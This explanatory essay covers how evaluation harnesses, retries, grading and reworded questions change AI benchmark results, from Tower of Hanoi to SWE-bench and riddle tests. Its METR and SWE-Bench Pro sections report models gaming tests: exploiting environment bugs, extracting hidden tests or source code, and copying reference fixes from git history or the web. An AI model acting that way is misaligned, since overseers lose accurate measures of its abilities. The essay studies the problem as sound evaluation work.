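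Shojaee and colleagues reply with the example of a different student, who complains about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. The teacher already has the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. This comparison fits a model that calls a ready-made Tower of Hanoi solver, but it fits less well when the model writes the solver. They add that a model that cannot reliably follow steps can hardly write complex code. On this puzzle, however, models did write correct code for a procedure they could not follow.

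Their stronger objection is that the program is probably in the training data. The model may have recalled a correct Lua function from a textbook. An evaluator could check by changing the puzzle so that the textbook program fails, for example by starting with the disks scattered over all three pegs. A model that understands the recursion should be able to adapt the program, while one that has only memorised it would print illegal moves. Opus and Lawsen did not run this test.

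If the evaluation is meant to measure planning, the program is relevant evidence, and requiring the full list of moves mostly adds irrelevant difficulty. But the standard Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning in either form, because the plan is so well known. Small river-crossing puzzles with limited boat capacity are better, because they require search but have short solutions. If the evaluation is meant to measure execution, meaning the ability to carry out a known procedure for a long time without a slip, then producing the list is the task, and writing a program avoids it. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) explicitly takes this position. It uses Tower of Hanoi to test whether a system can keep making correct moves, and leaves programs aside for that reason.

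Apple's researchers described their target as the ability to "understand problems, explore solution spaces, and execute logical steps", which combines understanding with execution. Their Tower of Hanoi results are good evidence of weak execution in models from early 2025, but we can infer little from them about whether those models understood the puzzle.

Chan's question about whole systems has a separate answer. If a system is asked for the moves and decides to write a program, runs it and returns all 32,767, it has done the original task. In Opus and Lawsen's test, a person decided that the answer should be a program, and no harness had to run it. Deciding to write a program is a small step for a current model, but a test that includes this step is easy to run.

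### Tools, stages and votes

A model with a tool for running code doesn't have to execute any of the puzzle's moves itself. Later experiments tested which part of the execution was failing by giving models more limited help.

Su and colleagues removed the need to remember where the disks are by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models' performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. They often returned to an earlier position and repeated what they had done there. Losing track of the disks was therefore not the only problem. Su and colleagues suggest that writing the list in one go may let a model recite a memorised solution. They ran each condition once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

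Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro try to solve the puzzle in stages, giving only the next few moves from the current position in each answer. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four, mostly by moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule. Since every answer was short, these failures are further evidence against the output limit as the explanation.

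*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had the opposite result. Its system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It gave each move to a separate agent, discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable, and kept taking votes on each move until one answer led by a fixed margin.

Voting is so effective here because each step is easy. Suppose again that a single answer is right 99 per cent of the time, that errors are independent, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If a move needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong move wins about (1/99)ᵏ of the time. Without voting, the chance of getting all million moves right is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to 34 per cent, and a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent.

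This shows that a system built from language models can execute a very long procedure if it corrects errors as it goes, but not that one model can do so in a single answer. People split the puzzle into single moves, and the harness removed the need to stay accurate for long. Voting is a general method and reveals nothing about the solution, but splitting the work this finely is possible only for tasks where someone can define a step in advance.

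Work from 2026 has focused on why models fail. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had randomly shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper presents this as evidence that reasoning had not failed. Someone who counts reliable execution as part of reasoning could accept the curve and still disagree with that conclusion.

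*LEAD* (2026) measures execution more cleanly. It gives the model the optimal strategy, doesn't allow tools, and requires the model to write the resulting position after every move. An evaluator can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right move but recorded the position wrongly, which a list of moves alone doesn't show.

There seems to be no published result for the strongest models of late 2026 on Apple's original prompt. The collapse at seven or eight disks was observed in models from the first half of 2025, and models have since improved so much at other long tasks that it may no longer occur.

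## Retries, selected answers and shortcuts that count as success

The Tower of Hanoi dispute was about the form an answer should take. A harness can also change a task by changing which runs count as successes, even if the question and the form of the answer stay the same. In June 2026, this choice changed METR's estimate of one model's ability by a factor of more than twenty.

METR wanted the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this measure, defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a collection of software tasks. It runs the model on each one, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve, for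 a task that takes a person t hours, is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the probability that the model succeeds and b sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P(t) is one half, so h is the time horizon. A horizon of 11 hours means an even chance on tasks that take an expert 11 hours. The model itself may finish them much faster.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

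Sol often passed tasks by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same kind of harness.

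| How METR treats a cheating run | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, because an undetected successful cheat counts as an honest success. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure is far outside the range that the tasks cover. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in March METR (2026) had put the longest at under 30 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains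 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. These extend the range, but METR still has to decide how to count a run that cheats.

A model's success rate depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, cheats successfully five times and fails twice. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 80 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating runs, the rate is three out of five, or 60 per cent.

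Nobody knows how those five runs would have gone if the model had been unable to cheat. It might have failed or solved all of them, so its success rate without cheating over these ten runs is between 30 and 80 per cent. Discarding the five runs means assuming that they would have gone about as well as the others. That overestimates the success rate if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and underestimates it if the model takes shortcuts on tasks it could easily have done.

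METR's standard method therefore gives a cautious estimate of what Sol can do honestly, provided that METR caught the cheating. The highest figure is closer to a measure of how well Sol can pass tasks by any means. That ability might matter to someone studying whether a model can break out of its restrictions, but it isn't the ability to do long software projects. METR based its own judgement on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

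### Fixes left in a repository's history

The best way to find out what a model would have done without a shortcut is to block it and run the model again. Evaluators have done this with SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to repair a bug in a real open-source project. The original developers have already fixed each bug, and the grader runs the tests that came with their fix.

Programmers keep a project's past versions in a history, usually with a program called Git. The benchmark's containers set the code back to the version before the bug was fixed, but the history still held the later versions. An agent could look through them, find the one that fixed the bug and copy it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the official containers had this fault and warns that it could inflate scores. The stored fix is a clear case of an oracle, a source of correct answers that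 the agent would not have when working on an unsolved bug.

SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later history from the containers to close the leak. The same leak then turned up in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor made by Scale AI. Naman Jain of Cursor, a coding-tool company, describes one such run in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, found the later version with the fix, read the changes and applied them to its copy of the code with a single command.

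Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 9 per cent of them, the model had extracted the fix from the repository's history, and in 57 per cent it had found the fix on the public web. Cursor then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7 to 54.0. Because Cursor made both changes at once, the drops can't be attributed to the history alone, and for Opus the web was probably the larger source of leaked fixes.

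The rerun also shows that a simple correction would have made Opus's score far too low. The auditor judged that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful runs. Counting those runs as failures would have left a score of about 32 per cent, less than half of what the model achieved once the answers were out of reach. Opus had evidently looked up many fixes that it could have written itself. The ten-run example allows for this possibility, and here the honest rate was much nearer the top of the range. The same may not be true of Sol, whose tasks and methods of cheating were different.

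Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, or about two-thirds.

It also explains how two findings about an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, can both be right. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found that about a quarter of the model's reviewed passes on SWE-Bench Pro involved taking the fix from the history, yet the model's score fell by less than one point in Cursor's test. The model may have been able to solve most of those bugs without the history. Some of the searches may also have found nothing useful, since AI Engineer describes Datacurve's figures as attempts to recover a fix, not confirmed recoveries.

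How much history to remove depends on what a developer would have. Cursor deleted all of it before each run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing only what came after the bug report and also blocking the network. Epoch AI's version stays closer to the original task, because programmers often read old changes to find out how a bug got in. Removing this legitimate source of information may make some bugs harder to fix than they were for the original developers.

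Running a model in a sealed container does not remove what it memorized in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of the original benchmark, after finding that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

### The chance that at least one attempt is right

A model doesn't have to cheat for a generous definition of success to raise its score. The evaluator can simply let it try several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

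pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance that at least one answer is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the system has to hand in one of its ten answers and picks it at random, that answer still has a 10 per cent chance of being right, so the model is no more reliable than before. The 65 per cent applies to the whole set of ten, which is of little use to someone who can't tell which answers are right.

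The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time on half of a benchmark's tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is again 10 per cent, but its pass@10 is only half of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 45 per cent, because retries never help on the second half. An evaluator who puts the average rate into the formula would report 65 per cent.

Whether running a task several times makes a test more lenient depends on how the runs are scored. METR runs each task about eight times to measure p more precisely, and every run counts towards the estimate. Pass@8 would credit the model with the task if at least one of the eight runs succeeded.

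### Who picks the answer

The value of a set of attempts depends on how the final answer is chosen from them. If the evaluator compares all ten answers with the answer key and reports the best, this is selection by an oracle, and the score is the full pass@k. It resembles Tao's example of an Olympiad team leader who submits only the best of six students' solutions, except that the leader has to judge which is best.

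A system can also choose among its ten answers itself, either by having the model reread them and pick the most convincing or by taking the most common one. If the model picks a right answer with probability d when the ten include one, the system succeeds with probability d × pass@k, which is about 33 per cent when d is 50 per cent. Any gain over a single attempt comes from the system itself, because it receives nothing except the question. The task stays the same as long as its limits on time and computing allow ten attempts.

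A checker that people would have in ordinary use falls between these two cases. A programmer can run a project's existing tests, a mathematician working in Lean can have the computer check a proof, and the agents that looked for vulnerabilities for Anthropic could run a program and see whether it crashed. Such checkers are rarely perfect. Suppose that one accepts every right answer but also a tenth of the wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer that passes. Each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about 53 per cent of the answers that pass are right. There is an 88 per cent chance that an answer passes within ten attempts, so the system succeeds about 46 per cent of the time. Extra attempts can raise this to 53 per cent at most, and any further improvement requires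 a better checker.

| How the system arrives at one answer | Success rate | Same task as a single attempt? |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% | Yes |
| Ten attempts, picked at random | 10% | Yes, within the same limits |
| Ten attempts, picked by the model (d = 50%) | 33% | Yes, within the same limits |
| Up to ten attempts, imperfect checker | 46% | Yes, if users would have the checker |
| Ten attempts, picked with the answer key | 65% | No |

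The same program can be a fair checker in one evaluation and an oracle in another. On SWE-bench, anyone working on the bug can use the project's existing tests, but not the hidden ones, because the developers wrote those to go with the fix. A harness that lets an agent resubmit until the hidden tests pass turns the grader into an oracle. Sol did something close to this itself when it used intermediate submissions to learn about METR's hidden tests.

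### Rerunning crashed runs and wrong answers

Evaluators also repeat runs that equipment failures interrupt. Suppose a model with a 60 per cent success rate attempts 100 tasks, and ten of the runs crash because a server goes down. The model succeeds in 54 of the other 90. Counting the crashes as failures would give a success rate of 54 per cent, which is too low. If the evaluator repeats the ten crashed runs, about six succeed, which brings the rate to about 60 per cent, the correct figure.

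Now suppose that no run crashes and the evaluator reruns the tasks that the model got wrong. The model gets 60 of 100 tasks right at first. A second attempt at the other 40 succeeds about 24 times, which raises the score to 84 per cent. A third attempt at the remaining 16 raises it to nearly 94. These new scores are pass@2 and pass@3, since the evaluator uses the answer key to choose which tasks to retry. The arithmetic assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. In practice the failed tasks are harder on average, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still come from selection.

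Rerunning a test after a server failure is harmless because the failure has nothing to do with the quality of the answer. But many crashes result from the agent's own work. If an agent writes a program that uses up all the memory and brings down its container, repeating the run would erase a real failure. A sound rule is therefore set before anyone has seen a grade. It lists the faults that justify a rerun and applies to every run with one of those faults, whether or not the run would have passed.

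Dan and colleagues published their retry rule for one of their experiments, which ran three models in three scaffolds each. They kept every passing grade. If a run without one hit the 50-minute limit or failed because of an infrastructure fault, they reran it once with fewer runs in parallel and counted the second result.

This rule means rerunning some wrong answers. A run can end late because the machine was overloaded, which is a good reason to retry it under a lighter load, but it can also end late because the model was making no progress. If 10 per cent of a model's runs ended late without passing, and 60 per cent of the repeats succeeded, the rule would add six percentage points to its pass rate. Dan and colleagues applied the rule identically to all nine combinations, which makes their comparison fairer, although a slow combination would still get more retries than a fast one. They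 were stricter about 13 of the 5,778 runs, in which the grader crashed because the scaffold had given the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used. They counted these as failures, although METR would probably call them spurious.

Dropping a task raises the same worry as repeating a run, but an evaluator can calculate the most it could distort a score. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. This could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model solved every other task and none of those 16. The real effect is probably far smaller. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini scores 59.9 per cent with the 16 tasks and would score 59.8 without them.

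### When the user or the attacker could try again

Pass@k is the right measure when the test represents someone who has k attempts and can recognise a success. Someone searching for vulnerabilities can run an agent a thousand times and keep the one run that crashes the program. A single-run test would understate what that person could do with the model. METR's general view that estimates of danger should err on the high side also supports counting repeated attempts in such cases.

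Not every attacker can fail without consequences. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after each failure the defender notices and shuts the attacker out with probability d. Let S be the attacker's overall chance of success. Either the first attempt works, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker is back at the start:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

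If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who is never noticed will eventually succeed. If the defender notices one failure in five, the attacker's chance drops to 36 per cent. If every failure gives the attacker away, it is 10 per cent, the same as for a single attempt. Evaluators should therefore base the number of tries allowed in a test on the target and its defences, and set it before looking at the scores.

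Ordinary users also get more than one try, but checking each answer takes time. A programmer who has to read ten proposed repairs to find the good one may prefer to write the repair alone. Users can tell the model what was wrong, which helps more than a blind retry. In a study where software maintainers reviewed repairs that had passed SWE-bench's automated grader, METR (2026) pointed out that the models had one attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after comments. Letting a model revise too would bring the test closer to real use. The comments would have to be ones a maintainer could make without seeing the reference fix, and evaluators would have to count the reviewer's time among the resources used.

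## Reworded questions whose correct answer changes

When evaluators change a question, they usually want to find out whether a model understands it or has only memorised it. In a paraphrase test, they ask the same question in different words and compare the scores. The test assumes that the new wording keeps both the correct answer and the difficulty. If so, a fall in accuracy is evidence that the model is sensitive to wording or had memorised the original. If the rewording changed the answer or the difficulty, the model may just have done worse on a different question.

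The question "A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" has the answer 80 / 0.8 = $100, because $80 is 0.8 times the old price. A hasty rewording might be "A coat costing $80 is discounted by 20%. What does it cost now?" The numbers and most of the words are the same, but the answer is now 80 × 0.8 = $64, and the question is easier because the solver no longer has to work backwards. A rewording that keeps the answer at $100 can also make the question easier, for example by mentioning that $80 is four-fifths of the old price, which lets the solver skip the hardest step.

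Now suppose that an evaluator writes 50 rewordings of questions that a model normally gets right 95 per cent of the time. Forty are faithful, and the model still gets 95 per cent of them right. The other ten accidentally change the answer, as in the coat example, and the model gets 60 per cent of those right. Its overall accuracy is

(40 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.60) / 50 = 44 / 50 = 88%.

Accuracy on the faithful rewordings hasn't changed, so the whole seven-point drop comes from the ten altered questions. Those questions may be harder or ambiguous, or the model may be giving the old answers as if the questions hadn't changed. The evaluator might wrongly report that rewording itself lowered the model's accuracy.

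This calculation assumes that the evaluator updated the answer key. With the old key, the grader marks $64 wrong, and the six correct answers to altered questions count as mistakes. The score is 76 per cent, or up to 84 per cent if the model's four wrong answers match the old key. A model that got all ten altered questions right would also score 76 per cent, while one that overlooked every change and repeated the old answers would score 96 per cent.

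### Edits that were supposed to keep the meaning

Researchers who study adversarial text look for small edits that make a language model err. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes, for example from positive to negative for a film review. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although many readers would also call the edited phrase negative.

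Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale where 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant "agree". The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. Both averages are well below "agree", but they don't show what share of the edits changed the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler accept only much closer synonyms, compare the meaning of whole sentences more strictly and pass a grammar check. The average ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate on five sets of texts fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent. Some of the lost attacks were probably valid, since a strict filter also rejects faithful edits. Still, most of the apparent weakness depended on loose synonyms. When they lifted only the limit on how far a new word could be from the old one, the success rate rose back to 53–87 per cent. Lifting only the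 grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points.

GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's when both followed the same rules. TextFooler had appeared to be the better attack because it used a looser definition of a synonym.

Even an edit that preserves the meaning can change the correct answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore" in a passage that a model has to classify as Modern or Early Modern English.

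### Correct answers that the grader misses

A paraphrase test can also go wrong when the question hasn't changed, because different instructions lead a model to phrase its answer differently. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) kept the questions of six benchmarks fixed and varied the surrounding instructions, using 12 templates. For instance, some templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers. The researchers graded the answers of seven models in two ways. One was a mechanical rule, which for multiple-choice questions compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. The other was a second language model that read the written answer and judged whether it matched the correct one.

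On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the mechanical rule, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points under that rule and half a point with the model as judge. The ranking of models also became much more stable with the judge. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary.

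On the multiple-choice questions, the two methods differ in more than grading, because one asks for probabilities instead of letting the model write an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of rigid grading from the effect of asking for probabilities. Both are part of the harness, so the instability came from there and not from the models' knowledge of science.

Some sensitivity remained when people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. This figure was only 52 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so the template could decide whether the model was right on nearly half of them. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact. That fairly describes the average scores, where gains and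 losses largely cancel, but not the answers to individual hard questions.

A judge model can be sensitive to wording too. *JudgeSense* (2026) tests this by giving the judge each of 880 items under two differently worded instructions. It also notes that a judge sometimes gives different answers to an identical prompt. The same is true of any model that samples its answers, so an evaluator needs to rerun the original prompt before attributing a changed answer to the new wording.

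### Medical questions with the correct option removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the correct answers to 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. They replaced each correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions, and the researchers used the 68 for which the new option was correct. Without this review, up to 32 questions would have had a wrong or doubtful answer key.

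Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with a prompt to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38.2 |

Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, one model lost 18 questions, another 23 and the third 25, but the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many. The published confidence intervals are also doubtful, because their limits all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 74, not 68.

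Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. The medical facts are the same, but the original version only requires the test-taker to find the most plausible option, while the altered version requires enough confidence to reject every specific option on the list.

An unsure test-taker will therefore lose marks even without having memorised anything. Suppose a student knows the answers to 70 per cent of the questions and picks the most plausible option for the rest, getting half of those right. The student scores 85 per cent on the original exam. On the altered exam, all of the guesses are wrong, and the score drops to 70 per cent.

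This could explain DeepSeek-R1's result, since it got 5 original questions wrong and 6 more wrong after the rewording. It is a less plausible explanation for Llama-3.3-70B, which got 13 wrong and then 26 more, because its guesses on the original questions would have had to be right two-thirds of the time. For o3-mini, which got 3 wrong and then 11 more, the guesses would have had to be right nearly four-fifths of the time.

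Human students also lose marks when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In a study by David DiBattista and colleagues, cited in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), their average score fell from 61.4 to 41.8 per cent. This drop of about 20 points is larger than the drops for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but smaller than those for the other four models. The comparison is rough, because the students took different exams and started from a much lower score. A clinician checked Bedi and colleagues' questions, but nobody sat both versions of the exam, so they had no human comparison of their own.

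Without one, the study is good evidence that these models did worse when all the listed options were wrong, but only weak evidence that they match patterns where a doctor would reason. This drop in performance could still matter in a hospital, where someone may ask a model to choose among treatments that are all unsuitable. To test clinical reasoning more directly, an evaluator could remove the options and ask for the diagnosis or treatment.

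Tam and colleagues ran a larger experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. Across 28 models, accuracy fell by 30 to 50 per cent when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8 to 65.7 per cent. Scores stayed close to the originals when the phrase replaced a wrong option, so its presence alone didn't cause the drop. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a solver can work out the answer and then see that it is missing, and largest in subjects like business ethics, where test-takers usually have to compare the options.

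Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" can make a question ambiguous. One of Tam and colleagues' examples asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. With "a fetus" removed, "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer, so "none of the above" is no longer clearly right. They tried to exclude such questions but left most of the sorting to GPT-4o. It agreed with people on only 72.4 per cent of a 200-question sample, so some ambiguous questions probably remained.

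They also trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on this format. Its accuracy when the correct option was missing doubled from 28.5 to 57.7 per cent, while its score on ordinary questions hardly changed. The model evidently had knowledge that it couldn't use in this format before training. But its accuracy when "none of the above" was a wrong option fell from 64.1 to 54.7 per cent, so it had partly learned to pick that option more often, which METR would call a tradeoff.

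### False-belief stories with the answer reversed

Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs, part of what they call theory of mind. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands the story will say that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved such tasks about as well as nine-year-olds.

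Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that "chocolate" was no longer a good answer, and recorded the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to that word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Change to the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
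| Sam can't read | Nothing definite | 98% |
| A friend she believes told her it holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

Four alterations to a story about a hidden cat had similar results. When asked where the man who had moved the cat thought it was, GPT-3.5 gave the old location a probability of 99 per cent.

There are good reasons to count these failures against the model. The altered stories are short and in plain English, and anyone who follows what Sam can see and know should answer correctly. Faithful paraphrases would not have exposed the problem, because they keep the answer the same, so a model that ignores the details and repeats a familiar answer would still be right. Ullman adds that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody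 should average the results and conclude that it has learned to multiply.

The counterargument is that these are new questions and Ullman tested no people on them, so Kosinski's comparison with nine-year-olds doesn't apply to them. Some of the alterations are also unclear. If Sam can't read and can't see inside, she has no particular belief about the contents, but the sentence GPT-3.5 had to complete assumes that she does. The story about the man who moved the cat says that he doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, which a reader could take to mean that he doesn't know where the cat is now.

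The alterations may also test a different skill. Ullman accepts that some failures could come from misunderstanding the scene rather than the characters' minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, edited the transparent-container story in small steps to find where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it. A model that misunderstands the story in this way might still track false beliefs correctly if the story said outright that Sam saw the popcorn.

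The altered stories therefore fairly test the broad claim that a model can read a story and work out what its characters believe. They are poor evidence about whether it can work out false beliefs in particular, and comparing models with children requires children's answers to the same stories.

GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to changes in form that did not alter the question. Ullman first reported that it also failed the transparent-bag story on a second prompt, which asked what Sam loves eating. He later found that his text had contained an extra space. Without it, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", the correct answer.

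According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 later reached human level on standard false-belief tasks, although it had probably seen many of them in training. It sometimes failed reworded versions of a harder test that asks what one character thinks another believes. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so a newer model's success on them would be hard to interpret. He warned that publishing a full set of variations would let later models learn them.

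### Riddles with the trick removed

Later researchers applied Ullman's method to puzzles and added some of the controls his test lacked. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving it takes ingenuity. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both will turn maroon.

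OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 per cent of the original puzzles and 74.2 per cent of the trivial ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 93.8 to 62.9 per cent, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4 to 17.5. The edits made the puzzles much easier, so the drops can't be due to greater difficulty, as they might be for the medical questions.

For 64 of the puzzles, the researchers also moved the trivial version to a new setting, for example by turning the chameleons into football fans. The logic stayed the same, but the text no longer resembled the famous puzzle.

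| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison scored 5 to 19 points higher in the new setting. This is direct evidence that the resemblance to a familiar puzzle caused some of the mistakes. It can't have caused all of them, because Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed a third of the questions meant to be obvious when nothing in them looked familiar.

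Part of that remainder may come from the grading. People graded the full set of 97, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91 of the originals (93.8 per cent). Even if those included all 33 puzzles outside the smaller set, it solved at least 58 of the 64, or 91 per cent, yet the table lists 72 per cent. The researchers chose the 64 because a program could check their answers, and the program may have marked some correct answers wrong. Grading only final answers can also make a model look better than it is. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 correctly answered yes, but it reached that answer by misapplying the proof for the hard version.

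Malek and colleagues don't report human scores on the trivial puzzles, but Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) do for a similar test in *The Riddle Riddle*. They took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six each.

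| Test-taker | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

The human score shows that ordinary readers can solve most of the altered riddles, so a model that gets a third of them right has real difficulty with them. The comparison between people and models is less fair on the original riddles, because the researchers excluded a person's answer if that person already knew the riddle but made no such exclusion for the models.

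The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that some riddles had other valid answers. For example, the cowboy who leaves on Monday could still own a horse called Sunday. Accepting such answers raised the human score on genuine riddles from 36.7 to 50.5 per cent. To avoid this problem, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) turns open riddles into closed questions and checks that models' responses converge on a single answer. That check is weaker than asking people, since models may agree only because they have all memorised the same riddle.

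Fascendini and colleagues report that they ran all nine models without extended reasoning and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while the human participants had no time limit. This was a weak setup for the models, so their scores are lower bounds on their ability. Letting a model reason before it answers would be ordinary elicitation, because it changes neither the riddle nor its correct answer. Reasoning might not remove the problem, since the reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost many points on Malek's puzzles. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in either study and may do better.

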